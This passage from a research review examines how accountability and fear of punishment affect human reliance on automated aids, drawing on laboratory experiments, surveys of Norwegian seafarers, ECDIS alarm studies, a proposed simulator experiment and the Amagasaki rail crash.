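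Participants who learned about possible errors checked more, but to the researchers' surprise, those who learned about their responsibility did not. Participants who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants.

The treatment differed from the one in the student flight simulations, which would explain the apparent contradiction between the results. Telling people that a decision is theirs states a responsibility but doesn't create much accountability, because it doesn't tell them that anyone will ask about the decision. The watchkeeping code does the same for the officer of the watch, so repeating its wording in a company circular is unlikely to make officers look out of the window for fishing boats.

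Other experiments support the value of warnings. Kupfer and colleagues recount that in one of the NASA-funded studies, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Participants who had been taught about automation bias and told to verify the aid did better than those who had not. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes more recent experiments in which warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's biases. In the first, some participants were told what percentage of the system's recommendations were wrong, others were told what percentage were right, and a control group was told neither.

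An error warning works through trust, because it changes what people believe about the aid. It could also reduce the blame an officer faces, since mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist once they knew the AI's error rate.

### When someone is watching how much you rely on the machine

Accountability can reduce automation errors, but it can also make people use a machine more or less because of how that will look to others. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked people to imagine owning a house and to estimate its value. Some were deciding whether to sell it, while others were reporting its value on a business loan application. The researchers expected the second group to feel more accountable because a lender would scrutinise their figure. Participants made a first estimate, received another from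 either a human estate agent or a valuation algorithm, and then gave a final one. Some also learned that the adviser had a high but imperfect accuracy rate.

The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who starts at $300,000, is advised $340,000 and settles on $310,000 has moved a quarter of the way to the advice, which is a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

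When participants knew nothing about the adviser's accuracy, they gave the algorithm more weight if they were reporting to a lender than if they were deciding whether to sell. A follow-up experiment suggests the reason is that an algorithm's figure looks impartial, which is useful to someone who expects to defend it. In that experiment, people whose goal was to be objective preferred the algorithm to the human more strongly than people whose goal was to be accurate.

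Stating the accuracy rate increased reliance on the human adviser in both situations, and on the algorithm when participants were deciding whether to sell. It had less effect on reliance on the algorithm when they were reporting to a lender. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that accountable people look harder at an adviser's imperfections, and that people forgive a machine's less readily. An imperfect accuracy rate may then count against the algorithm almost as much as it counts in its favour.

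The experiment's two situations differ in more than accountability, since a loan applicant may want a high valuation while a seller mainly wants to make a sensible decision. The experiment also measures how much people relied on the machine, but not whether they were wise to do so. Still, it is a clear case of people relying on a machine more when others will judge their answer.

David Almog, who also led the tennis study, found the reverse in a more recent paper, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2026). He hired 450 remote workers in the United States to categorize images with the help of AI recommendations. The workers were competing for a contract extension, which depended on an evaluator's feedback. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, workers followed its recommendations less, and their performance fell.

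The workers knew that the evaluator had instructions to judge how accurate they would be on the same task with the same AI, so following good advice should have counted in their favour. Presumably they worried that relying on the AI would make them look less able. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), an earlier online experiment, found that people disregard AI advice and do worse because they care how others see them, even when no money depends on others' opinions.

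In the threshold model, this has an equal and opposite effect to a fixed penalty for overriding. A personal penalty *d* for following the AI, whether it is right or wrong, lowers the threshold to (*L* − *d*) / 2*L*. If the embarrassment is 40% as bad as a mistake, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the worker rejects some advice that is almost 70% likely to be right.

Workplace pressure can also push people towards relying on the machine. *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) reports four studies modelled on classic research into social conformity, in which people go along with a group against their own judgment. Liel and Zalmanson propose that people give in to algorithms partly because workplaces treat algorithms as legitimate. A similar pressure could affect a junior officer on a ship whose owner has just bought a collision-avoidance aid and wants it used.

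None of these studies varies trust and accountability separately to measure how each affects reliance. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026) describes an experiment designed to do this, which began collecting data in 2026. About 400 people will forecast product demand, most of them with help from an AI tool. The experiment will vary what participants read about the tool's development and reliability, and whether they or a separate team of analysts answer for its errors. A second experiment of the same size will separate the effects of who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the tool's output. The trial is due to run until December 2027 and has no results yet.

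### What determines the direction of the effect

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability, the task and the interface among the factors that seem to affect how strong and persistent automation bias is. The experiments suggest more specific conditions under which accountability makes people check automated output.

The effect of accountability depends partly on timing. Wilkins summarises a 1999 review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before deciding. People who have not yet chosen can prepare for questions by looking at the evidence, while those who have already chosen are more likely to prepare a defence. Officers know in a general way that they are accountable, but they often learn which decision will be questioned, and on what grounds, only after they have made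 it. A master who writes in the standing orders "I will ask whether you looked out of the window before any turn" is more likely to get a good lookout than one who first asks the next morning.

Lerner and Tetlock also favoured audiences who ask about the process over those who care only about the outcome. The automation experiments support this only indirectly, because none of them compared process and outcome accountability in groups using the same faulty aid. Wilkins's interview was about strategy, a matter of process, and it made participants more generous to the machine without clearly improving their performance. In the flight simulations, the successful treatments held students accountable for accuracy and overall performance, which are closer to outcomes, although the students could have met those standards only by watching their instruments.

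Experiments with bonuses come closer to rewarding outcomes alone, and their results are mixed. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings and got 80% of them right. The offer did not raise their overall accuracy, with or without AI assistance. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) compared incentive schemes in an experiment with 180 people. Dynamic incentives reduced overreliance on AI and improved results, but static ones led participants to pursue the reward at the expense of the task. A fixed penalty for a bad result might similarly encourage officers to put avoiding the penalty ahead of the task, for example by recording an echo as "not visible" because nobody can prove otherwise.

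Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability helped most when people did not know what their audience thought. People who know can give the audience what it wants, which probably explains much of the conflict between the house-price and image-sorting experiments. Participants in the house-price experiment relied on the algorithm because a lender seemed likely to value an objective figure, whereas the image-sorting workers relied on their own judgment because an evaluator deciding whom to keep seemed likely to value skill. Officers can rarely be unsure what their audience thinks, because they have usually read the company's procedures, sailed with the master and heard what happened to the last person who ignored the aid.

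Finally, accountability can reduce errors only if people have the means to find them. In the flight simulations, students could check the automation at a glance against gauges that were always right. The previous section's model shows why people stop checking when the effort outweighs the benefit they expect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. An officer who has two minutes to judge a faint echo is worse off than these participants, because the officer may be unable to tell whether there is a boat, even with more effort.

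### From an interview to the loss of a licence

No participant in these experiments risked prosecution, dismissal, a fine or the loss of a licence for relying on an aid wrongly. Almog's workers had the most at stake, and at worst their short online job would not continue. The other participants faced an interview, a stranger's opinion or the loss of a bonus. Experiments will not close this gap, because no ethics committee would approve one that sent participants to prison for their errors.

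Researchers can raise the pressure somewhat. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) describes ways to get people in a low-stakes task to treat AI advice as though more depended on it. It also found that explanations of the AI's output, which designers often add to help people judge it, increased overreliance. But this pressure ends with the experiment, whereas a criminal charge can affect an officer for years, and the officer may also have to live with having killed someone.

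A heavier penalty may not just produce more of the same effect as a mild one. Some of the benefit of accountability in these experiments may come from making uninterested participants care about the task, which professionals already do. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) examined which experiments had found automation bias. Many of those that did had paid online participants to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker where experts did work resembling their own jobs, and the four studies that found none had all used experts in this way. If officers are already trying to get the decision right, there is less carelessness for a further threat to reduce, but the threat can still change which mistake they prefer to make. The pilots' failure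 to respond to imposed accountability is consistent with this, although one experiment is weak evidence.

The threats also differ in likelihood. A student who expects an interview in an hour is almost certain that it will happen, so the interview is more like the master's questions after a watch than a prosecution. The flight simulations give some reason to think that such questions would make a junior officer check the aid more, but how long the effect would last is unknown. Wilkins notes that most accountability experiments have been short. The students in the NASA simulations spent little more than an hour at their screens, whereas an officer may stand watches with the same aid for months.

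## What ships' officers say and do about automation

Researchers have also surveyed seafarers about automation, sailed with them and watched them in simulators. Most of this work concerns trust, skills or equipment design. Researchers have rarely asked officers what they expect to happen to them if they rely on a machine and it turns out to be wrong.

### Trusting the autopilot, doubting the autonomous ship

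The largest survey comes from Norway. In 2023 almost 6,900 people working on Norwegian ships answered questions about automation, including 2,016 bridge officers, the masters and mates who navigate. (Norwegian SciTech News' *Proud seafarers have strong doubts about the safety of autonomous ships* puts the number of bridge officers above 8,000, but the analysis of officers' answers covers 2,016.)

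*Increased autonomy of maritime transport*, by the doctoral researcher Aalberg, reports seafarers' trust on a scale from 1 to 5. Officers averaged 4.08 for trust in the automation they already had, measured by statements such as "I can rely on the automated shipboard systems". Trust in increased autonomy averaged 2.19 across all the seafarers, measured by statements such as one that self-driving vessels would make seafaring safer. The first figure describes equipment that officers use every day, while the second reflects expectations about ships that few of the seafarers can have encountered, so the gap does not show that trust in any one system has fallen.

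Aalberg attributes the high figure to officers' control over the autopilot, which they can turn off when they see fit, Norwegian SciTech News reports. The master of a highly autonomous ship could lose much of that control but remain responsible for the ship, so some of the doubt about autonomy may be reluctance to answer for a machine's decisions. The survey can't test this idea because Aalberg's analysis did not include fear of blame.

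The survey did measure professional commitment, which includes pride in being a seafarer. Each additional point of commitment went with 21% lower trust in autonomy, after adjustment for age, experience, ship type, trust in existing automation and other factors. Most officers probably differ from each other by much less than a point, though, because commitment averaged 4.67 out of 5 and about half the respondents gave the highest possible score for pride. According to the abstract of *Pride and mistrust*, Aalberg's 2024 article on these results, the model explained little of the variation in trust. The link with commitment was strongest among younger officers.

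In his 2026 doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology*, Aalberg argues that officers' mistrust may come from an unspoken worry that autonomous ships will leave less room for seamanship and professional judgment. A fear of being blamed for things they don't control could produce much the same answers on a questionnaire, and only a survey that asked about both could distinguish them.

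### What officers wrote when asked about safety

About half of the officers (1,009) also wrote comments on what matters for the safety of automated and autonomous ships. Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik analysed these with a statistical method that groups words that often occur together, and found twelve topics. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* lists them with examples. Several topics concern the machinery, such as its reliability, backup systems and performance in bad weather. Others concern people, including the need for enough crew, someone able to take manual control, and training on systems that are easy to use. Officers also wanted a gradual introduction with crews still on board.

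None of the twelve topics is blame, liability or punishment. The closest comments are about who will do a job, for example "Who will evacuate passengers?", and none of the published ones is about who will be held responsible if the job goes wrong. Aalberg's slides list "Responsibility" among other issues but contain no quoted comment about it.

This is weak evidence that officers don't worry about blame. They were answering a question about safety, and an officer who fears prosecution might not consider that a safety factor. The method also finds themes that many people share, so a concern that only twenty officers raised could be absorbed into a broader topic. The comments do show that many officers worry about their own dependence on machines. One wrote that crews were becoming lazy "because they expect an alarm on absolutely everything".

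### The ferry crews who ignored an alarm on purpose

Aalberg and his colleagues also spent nine days on highly automated car ferries on three Norwegian routes, where they interviewed 31 seafarers. Most were captains or other deck officers, but some were engineers or ratings. The ferries had an auto-crossing system, which follows a fixed route and adjusts course and speed to stay on it. The system doesn't warn of collisions or avoid them, so someone must keep a full lookout.

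The crews trusted the system highly and sometimes relied on it too much. Their trust had grown with use, and they judged the system by whether it did what they would have done themselves. They also worried about how using it would look, for example that passengers might wonder what the captain was doing. The image-sorting workers had a similar fear that relying on AI would make them seem less able. The published findings do not link the crews' concern about reputation to how often anyone used the system.

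In fog, some ferry crews made a habit of breaking a written safety rule. As a ferry nears the dock, the system sounds an alarm for the navigator to take over, which the safety procedures require. If nobody responds, the ferry makes an emergency stop and holds its position. These crews ignored the alarm so that the ferry would hold still while they studied their surroundings before docking. Aalberg asks whether this was a skilful adaptation or a drift towards unsafe practice.

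Leaving the alarm unanswered was also a legal risk. If another vessel had struck the waiting ferry, an inquiry would have found that the crew had broken a procedure requiring them to answer it. The crews may have thought such an accident too unlikely to matter, or believed they could defend a decision that made docking safer. Aalberg doesn't say which, or whether the ferry company knew.

Some captains described a second conflict between rules and practice. On certain waters, ferries customarily give way to large cruise ships even when the collision regulations require the ferry to hold its course. An aid that applied the regulations strictly would advise the captain to hold course, and the captain would override it to avoid a danger that local custom had created. If a collision followed, the captain would have to explain overriding advice that appeared lawful.

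### Alarms that officers silence

The best evidence on everyday use concerns the electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS), which shows the ship's position on a digital chart and sounds an alarm if, for example, the ship leaves its route or heads for shallow water. After a series of groundings, the British and Danish accident investigation bodies (MAIB and DMAIB) examined how officers use it in practice. Their *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study* (2021) draws on interviews with 155 users and observations during voyages on 31 ships in 2018.

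Officers valued the continuous display of their position but disliked the alarms. The alarms go off more often in narrow channels, where officers are already watching the hazards closely, often with a pilot beside them. MAIB and DMAIB found that some officers disabled or silenced the alarms, while others routinely acknowledged them without checking the cause. Both habits spare officers the distraction but leave them without a warning when something is wrong.

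Officers had practical reasons for their choice of settings. The most important setting is the safety contour, the depth line that separates water the system treats as safe from water it treats as dangerous. Charts often contain too few depth lines for officers to set it usefully, and some isolated hazards trigger alarms whatever the settings. Many users were reluctant to change settings during a voyage because they did not know what the change would do. Company manuals also prescribed settings, which helped officers who understood the system poorly but could produce a stream of useless alarms in different waters. An officer who kept to the manual and silenced the alarms would be following the company's instructions but would have no working warning.

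The investigators cite a 2019 survey by Shipowners, a marine insurer, in which 45% of respondents agreed that crews silence alarms without investigating them. Third officers were the most likely to agree, at 60%, compared with 44% of masters. The question was about what happens on board, so these figures don't show how many respondents admitted doing it themselves. *From Paper to Digital*, which draws on a questionnaire completed by 154 seafarers, also reports inconsistent use of settings such as the safety contour, although most respondents thought ECDIS made navigation safer.

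Officers also disabled or ignored alarms on coastal and open-sea passages, where irritation is a weaker explanation. Alarms are rarer there and so less annoying, and they are more useful because a lone officer may not be looking at the screen. The investigators found this behaviour hard to understand. The officers may have kept habits they formed in busy channels.

MAIB and DMAIB argue that criticising officers for relying too heavily on ECDIS, or for not looking out of the window, is unlikely to work if the design causes the behaviour. The threshold model partly supports this view, because a penalty for silencing alarms gives officers a reason not to silence them but doesn't reduce the time it takes to investigate each false alarm. But the investigators did not compare ships with strict and lenient penalties, so their argument remains untested.

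### Working for the inspector

Officers must check the position on the screen independently, because the satellite signal can be wrong. They can lay the radar picture over the chart and see whether the coastlines match, or take bearings or distances from landmarks and plot the position by hand. Many officers preferred the overlay because it checks the position continuously and takes little effort, whereas plotting rarely turned up any discrepancy.

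Some inspectors did not accept the overlay. The master of a car carrier told the investigators that inspectors in Australia expected to see positions plotted on the ECDIS, and one argument against the overlay was that it is hard to audit. An officer who wants to pass an inspection has a reason to plot positions, which leaves a record, even if the overlay would reveal an error sooner. This is the clearest sign in the ECDIS study that accountability affects officers' checks on a machine, and it concerns how they check more than how much.

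The same gap between what inspectors can see and what happens at sea exists for other equipment. *The use of mandatory equipment on board cargo ships* (Sampson, Acejo and colleagues, 2016) draws on nine voyages, several hundred interviews, and questionnaires from 2,500 serving officers. Officers widely supported the bridge watch alarm, which sounds if the officer of the watch shows no sign of activity and may be asleep. Yet crews quite commonly switched it off for a time. Some found that alarms requiring a button press or a movement interrupted their work, and others saw no need for the alarm at night when a second person was on the bridge. Crews also silenced radio distress alarms without checking what had triggered them, because the alarms were loud and frequent.

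Such a ship can comply fully with the formal requirements. Its watch alarm is installed and works when an inspector tests it, and its chart system has the settings the manual requires. Records can also be misleading. Sampson and colleagues found that crews sometimes logged lifeboat drills they had not completed when the schedule left too little time. An inspector in port would struggle to find out what an officer did about an alarm at three in the morning. Detailed logs could change that, but an officer can press "acknowledge" within seconds and leave a record that looks diligent.

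International rules require the watch alarm, so switching it off already exposes a crew to sanctions. MAIB (2023) was still concerned that crews often circumvent both the alarm and the requirement for a dedicated lookout in darkness. The officers in the Cardiff study usually had permission from the captain, the person most likely to question them the next morning, which may help to explain why the legal risk didn't stop them. This fits the idea that a captain's reaction influences officers more than a distant authority's, but nobody asked the officers how likely they thought a penalty was.

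### Navigators and students with a collision-avoidance aid

ECDIS alarms warn the officer of a problem but don't suggest how to solve it. A Swedish simulator trial examined Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring, an aid from the marine technology company Wärtsilä that suggests a change of course or speed and can show on the chart how the traffic would then develop. The aid assumes that the other ships will hold their course and speed. Nineteen navigators, seven of them final-year students, sailed three-ship encounters both with and without it.

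Most officers liked the aid, especially its preview, and several compared it to a colleague who confirmed their plan. When its advice differed from their own plan early in an encounter, they tended to dismiss it quickly, and some considered it dangerous. When it had agreed with them at first, they were more tolerant of odd suggestions later. The ferry crews used a similar test. This is a reasonable way to begin, but agreement in easy encounters does not show that the aid can handle a hard one.

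One navigator said that officers must not be afraid to say the aid is wrong, and must make sure the decision is their own. This statement is about responsibility, but the researchers didn't examine what officers might be afraid of. Their results come from group interviews rather than a count of overrides, and 15 of the 19 navigators were positive about automated decision support before they tried it. The encounters took place in calm weather and good visibility.

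In the laboratory experiments reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), psychology students, not seafarers, steered a ship on a computer screen with the help of an aid called Caskade. In the first experiment, 72 students each handled 40 encounters, 32 of which required a turn. Caskade recommended the wrong direction in four of these. The students knew that it was imperfect but not how often it failed. After each encounter they received a score based on how far apart the ships had passed, how little they had strayed from their course and whether they had followed the collision regulations.

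The students followed correct advice to turn right 82% of the time, but correct advice to turn left only 61% of the time. They had learned that the regulations favour turning right to pass behind the other ship. Many still preferred this conventional turn even though they knew that Caskade's advice already accounted for the rule. The mock jurors similarly preferred the standard chemotherapy dose. The students could lose only points. A ship's officer who could face a court over the same rule might be even more reluctant to turn left on a machine's advice.

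Trust and compliance had a correlation of 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for only about 20% of the differences in how often students followed the aid. This supports treating trust and reliance as separate. The task was much like an officer's, but the students faced no threat of punishment, so factors other than trust and fear of blame evidently affect reliance. An officer who follows an aid they distrust therefore isn't necessarily afraid of blame.

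In the second experiment, with 56 students, the aid was less reliable and its errors were concentrated in the hardest encounters. Compliance fell from 81% in the easiest encounters to 64% in the hardest. Students followed wrong advice 57% of the time and correct advice 75% of the time, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Showing them the aid's confidence in each recommendation made no detectable difference.

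### Sixty seafarers and a drifting compass

*Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025) tested 60 seafarers in a ship's bridge simulator, half of them qualified officers and half cadets with at least a year at sea. Each kept watch alone for 30 minutes while completing paperwork. After 12.5 minutes, the gyrocompass that guided the autopilot began to drift, pulling the ship off course by one degree a minute. The main display still showed the ship on course, but a second gyrocompass showed its true heading. An alarm sounded 12.5 minutes after the fault began.

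Only 18 of the 60 noticed the fault, nine of them before the alarm. Eighteen called the captain, eight switched the autopilot to the working compass, and three completed all the steps of a correct diagnosis.

Immediately before the exercise, half the participants had watched a five-minute video about situational awareness, complacency and automation bias, and the other half had watched one about the equipment. In the first group 50% noticed the fault, compared with 10% in the second. Nobody went without a video, so the study can't show how much the first video helped and how much, if at all, the second made people worse at noticing the fault. The effect might also fade within days, since the exercise came right after the videos.

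The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and got contradictory answers. Participants who noticed the fault were less likely to say they trusted automated systems they had trained on, but more likely to say they would trust the ship's system when tired. The researchers did not measure what participants thought would happen to them if they missed the fault. They suggest that some may have treated the exercise as an examination. If so, those participants were already under mild accountability, and most still missed the drift.

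### Fear of the office

The closest evidence on how fear affects decisions at sea is about managers rather than automation. *'Between a rock and a hard place'* (Sampson, Turgo and colleagues, 2019) used 303 interviews in which officers and engineers discussed incidents based on real events. It concluded that distrust between ship and shore, and the fears that came with it, affected officers' decisions and caused a degree of paralysis.

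*Mutual disrespect* (Linington, 2019) reports that some officers followed instructions they believed to be unsafe, but demanded them in writing. Some delayed while they waited for the office to decide, and others acted without approval and accepted the consequences. Many thought they could lose their jobs for disagreeing with managers. Almost a third of respondents said shore staff had prevented them from acting in the crew's best interests.

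An officer who obeys an instruction while believing it to be unsafe is relying on it without trusting it, as the threshold model predicts when overriding carries the heavier penalty. An officer who demands the instruction in writing is trying to reduce the penalty for following it. The officer might treat a recommendation from an approved aid the same way, with the log serving as the written instruction. But an aid, unlike a manager, cannot dismiss the officer or take part of the blame, so the comparison is most convincing where the company has ordered its officers to use the aid.

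### The missing experiment

No study appears to have linked seafarers' fear of punishment to whether they follow, check or override an automated aid. Those that come closest each leave out part of the question:

| Evidence | What it recorded about use | What it recorded about blame or punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Aalberg's survey of officers | Nothing | Nothing |
| Aalberg's ferry fieldwork | Observed habits | Worry about reputation |
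| MAIB and DMAIB on ECDIS | Observed and reported habits | Complaints about inspectors |
| Swedish navigator trial | Reactions to advice | A remark about owning the decision |
| Simulator study of 60 seafarers | Detection of one fault | Nothing |
| Pharmer and colleagues | Compliance with advice | A score, with no other penalty |
| Sampson and colleagues on ship and shore | Responses to managers, not machines | Fear of managers and dismissal |

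A simple first step would be to add two questions to a survey like Aalberg's, asking officers how an inquiry would treat them if they followed wrong advice and if they rejected right advice. The answers would give rough estimates of the penalties officers expect, which are *F* and *O* in the threshold model. They would not show whether those expected penalties change anyone's behaviour.

A simulator experiment could test this. Qualified officers would each handle 24 encounters with the same collision-avoidance aid, which would give wrong advice in three of them, making it as reliable as Caskade was in the first experiment. In those three, the recommended turn would lead towards a small boat that the officer could find on a second radar or by looking out of the window. Some correct recommendations would have to look doubtful, such as a turn to avoid a vessel hidden in rain, so that officers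 could also go wrong by overriding the aid. Wrongly following the aid and wrongly overriding it should lead to equally serious accidents.

The researchers would randomly assign officers to one of two penalty rules. Under the first, officers who had an accident after overriding the aid would lose part of their fee and have to explain the decision to a panel of captains, but those who had an accident after following the aid would face no penalty. The second rule would apply the same penalty only to officers who had an accident after following the aid. A third group would face no penalty, so the researchers could also test whether each rule changed behaviour compared with having no rule.

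The main measure would be how often officers overrode the aid, counted separately for wrong and right advice. A single rate would not show whether a rule changed how well officers told bad advice from good or only how readily they overrode it. Suppose that officers without a penalty overrode 60% of the wrong recommendations and 20% of the right ones. If those under the first rule overrode 40% and 10%, they would be about as good at telling the two apart but would need more doubt before overriding. If they overrode 80% and 10%, they would be telling the two apart better, presumably because they were checking more.

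The experiment needs a separate measure of checking, such as whether the officer consulted the second radar or went to the window before deciding. Eye-tracking, which the study of 60 seafarers lacked, would help. The threshold model predicts that officers will check more under the rule that punishes them for following the aid when this causes harm. Officers would also rate their trust in the aid before and after the session. If override rates differed between the rules but trust ratings did not, this would show that the penalty changed how much officers relied on the aid without changing what they believed about it.

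The main practical difficulty would be recruiting enough officers. If each officer saw only one wrong recommendation, the researchers would need about 90 officers per rule for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between override rates of 50% and 30%. Showing each officer three wrong recommendations would reduce that number, but with many more, officers would learn to distrust the aid.

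## Accidents in which automation and fear of blame played a part

No one has yet run an experiment like that, so the best evidence about operators who could lose their careers or their freedom comes from accidents, which investigators sometimes reconstruct to the second.

An accident report supports the claim that sanctions changed reliance only if it shows that the operator knew of the penalty, that the penalty influenced what they did, and that what they did was to follow, check or override an automated system. Knowledge of the penalty is easy to establish, since nearly every licensed professional knows they can lose their job over a mistake. Its influence is much harder to show, because that requires evidence of what the operator was thinking, and the operator may be dead or awaiting trial. The report also has to link the operator's actions to automation, because a frightened operator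 can make mistakes that have nothing to do with a machine. Even a report that showed all three would be evidence of a change in reliance, not in trust, unless it also established what the operator believed about the system.

### Amagasaki: the last minutes

On 25 April 2005 a commuter train derailed on a curve near Amagasaki, in western Japan, and hit a block of flats. The crash killed 106 passengers and the 23-year-old driver, and injured 562 others. The official report, the Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission's *鉄道事故調査報告書* (2007), reconstructs the journey from data recorders, radio recordings and the testimony of the conductor, who was in the rear cab.

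At Itami, the last stop before the curve, the train overran its stopping mark by about 72 metres and had to reverse. It left at 9:16:10, about 80 seconds late. The driver telephoned the conductor and asked him, in effect, to understate the overrun. The conductor replied that they had gone quite a long way. A passenger then knocked on the glass to ask why nobody had apologised for the delay, and the conductor hung up to deal with him. The driver could not have known about the passenger and may have thought the conductor was angry with him.

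The conductor apologised over the loudspeakers and then radioed the control centre on a channel the driver could hear. He believed the overrun was 30 or 40 metres, but he reported eight. He told investigators he had heard that drivers were treated leniently for overruns of about five metres, but five seemed too low a figure to claim.

Meanwhile the train had reached about 125 km/h, slightly over the line's limit of 120, and was coasting towards a curve with a limit of 70. To slow down in time with ordinary braking, the driver had to start by about 9:18:35. Around then, the controller was repeating the eight-metre figure back to the conductor. The driver did not brake until 9:18:50, after entering the curve at about 116 km/h and just as the controller started calling him on the radio. The first car tipped over four seconds later.

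The commission concluded that the driver had been distracted. It thought he was listening to the radio and working out a story that would fit the eight metres. He may also have been trying to take notes, since investigators found a red pencil in the cab and he had apparently taken off his right glove.

Investigators also considered whether he had taken the curve fast on purpose to make up time, and thought this unlikely. About 40 seconds earlier he had touched the brakes when the speedometer rose just above 120, so he was still paying some attention to speed limits. When he finally braked for the curve, he began with a moderate setting for 0.8 seconds, whereas someone knowingly taking the risk would have been ready to brake hard.

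### The penalty the driver feared

West Japan Railway (JR West) could send drivers who made mistakes to what *Legislation Governing Railway Safety in Japan* (Adachi, 2025) calls "day-shift retraining". The driver had been through it three times, for 18 days in all, and had received four reprimands or similar penalties. The most recent retraining followed a station overrun in June 2004, less than a month after he became a driver. He told a friend that the course was harsh and he couldn't see the point of it. He also said that another mistake would cost him his job as a driver. He knew of a colleague who had lost his driving job after reversing a train. Five days before the crash, another driver from the same depot had moved to a post looking after rolling stock.

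JR West treated drivers who hid an incident more harshly than those who reported one, but drivers who reported one could still face retraining. The Japan Times' *Driving a train under pressure* (2007) considered this pressure from management the more important part of the investigators' draft report, although the report gave excessive speed as the main cause of the accident.

The most direct evidence of how such pressure could affect a driver came from another driver who had once entered the same curve too fast. He told investigators that he had been thinking about the retraining he would face and what excuse he could give. The dead driver's thoughts can only be inferred from the radio traffic and what his friends remembered. Some drivers, though, said the retraining had done them good.

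The official wording is cautious. Investigators use four grades of certainty, according to *ＪＲ西日本 福知山線列車脱線事故 事故調査報告書に関する解説*, a later guide to the report by the commission's successor, the Japan Transport Safety Board. The board's summary of the findings, *福知山線列車脱線事故に係る鉄道事故調査報告書の概要*, puts the late braking and excessive speed in the second-highest grade and the driver's preoccupation with the radio and with excuses in the third. It puts the part played by JR West's discipline in the lowest grade, which means only that it is possible. According to the guide, investigators include such possibilities when they might help to prevent another accident.

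The driver clearly knew about the penalty, and it probably influenced him, though apparently not by changing a decision. If the investigators are right, he never weighed up whether to brake, because fear had taken up the attention he needed for braking. The threshold model leaves this out because it assumes that thinking about a penalty takes no attention, when in fact a driver composing an excuse at 120 km/h has less attention left for everything else.

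### What the automatic train stop did

Japan's national railway installed automatic train stop (ATS) equipment throughout its network after a disaster at Mikawashima in 1962. Originally, a bell rang in the cab as a train approached a red signal, and the emergency brake came on unless the driver braked and pressed a button within five seconds. A driver who had pressed the button could still release the brakes and run past the signal. JR West's improved version, ATS-SW, checks a train's speed at fixed points and applies the emergency brake if the train is going too fast. ATS-P continuously calculates the train's maximum permitted speed and slows it with the ordinary brakes. Both ATS-SW and ATS-P can protect a curve if the railway has installed the equipment before it.

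The driver had already encountered this equipment several times that morning. At about 8:24, when he was driving an earlier train some 50 seconds late, ATS-P braked it briefly before a bend. The commission thought he might have let this happen deliberately, to keep his speed up for as long as he could. If so, he was relying on the machine because he was late. But ATS-P braked about one train in 180 at that spot, largely because of a wrong setting, so the braking may not show that he relied on it.

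Half an hour later, he was bringing an empty train into Takarazuka and drove over a set of points at about 65 km/h, where the limit was 40. A red signal ahead set off the bell. He cut the power and braked within about a second, but he didn't complete the confirmation, so the emergency brake stopped the train. The signal triggered this stop, though Railway Gazette linked it to his speed when reporting the early findings.

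JR West's rules required the driver to call the controller before resetting the system, but he reset it without calling. The commission thought he probably knew the rule, because he had done well in his examinations and about 89% of the drivers it surveyed knew it. The commission could not establish whether he forgot the rule in the moment or chose not to report himself.

ATS-P reminds drivers of a scheduled stop. As the train approached Itami, a recorded woman's voice announced the stop with 643 metres to go, and the driver kept coasting. With 468 metres to go, a man's voice and an alarm sounded together. Drivers had instructions to apply the emergency brake at once when they heard this second warning, and the commission calculated that doing so would have stopped the train at its mark. The driver instead applied the ordinary brake and then added a backup brake meant for when the other brakes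 had failed.

The commission thought that one or both of two reasons explained his choice. He may have believed that the ordinary and backup brakes together were stronger than the emergency brake, which was the most common belief among the drivers the commission surveyed. Or he may have had the paperwork in mind, because drivers had to report any use of the emergency brake at the end of the shift, but not of the backup brake.

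The Amagasaki case comes closest to passing the test here. An automated system gave a warning with a prescribed response, and a driver who feared punishment responded in a way that left less to report. But a mistaken belief about brakes would explain his choice equally well. He also started braking straight after the alarm, so he does not seem to have doubted it.

JR West had not finished installing ATS at the fatal curve, so it did not slow the train there. The company had ATS-P protection on 94 curves elsewhere, but did not decide to pay for it on this line until September 2003 and planned to have it working in June 2005. National rules did not yet require it. The driver therefore had no automated advice to follow or override at the curve, and nothing in the reconstruction suggests he expected the equipment to brake for him. The crash is good evidence that fear can distract people from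 a task, but it shows almost nothing about trust in automation.

Prosecutors later charged Masao Yamazaki, a JR West president, with professional negligence over the curve. The Japan Times' *Butting into safety probes* (2009) reported that he had asked a member of the commission to delete or soften the passage saying that ATS would have prevented the accident. The final report kept the passage. Courts acquitted Yamazaki in Kobe in 2012 and three of his predecessors in a case that ended at the Supreme Court in 2017.

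### HMNZS *Manawanui*

In October 2024 the New Zealand navy's survey and diving ship *Manawanui* was mapping a reef off Upolu, in Samoa, when it failed to turn when ordered. The autopilot was still on and kept the ship heading for the reef, but the crew thought they had lost control of the thrusters that drove and steered it. Nobody confirmed that the ship was under manual control. It ran aground, caught fire and capsized. Rescuers saved all 75 people on board.

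According to *Court Martial for Manawanui officers* (Crisp, 2026), the navy's Court of Inquiry attributed the ship's loss partly to an inadequately trained crew failing to disengage the autopilot. The court also criticised the navy's planning, supervision and risk management.

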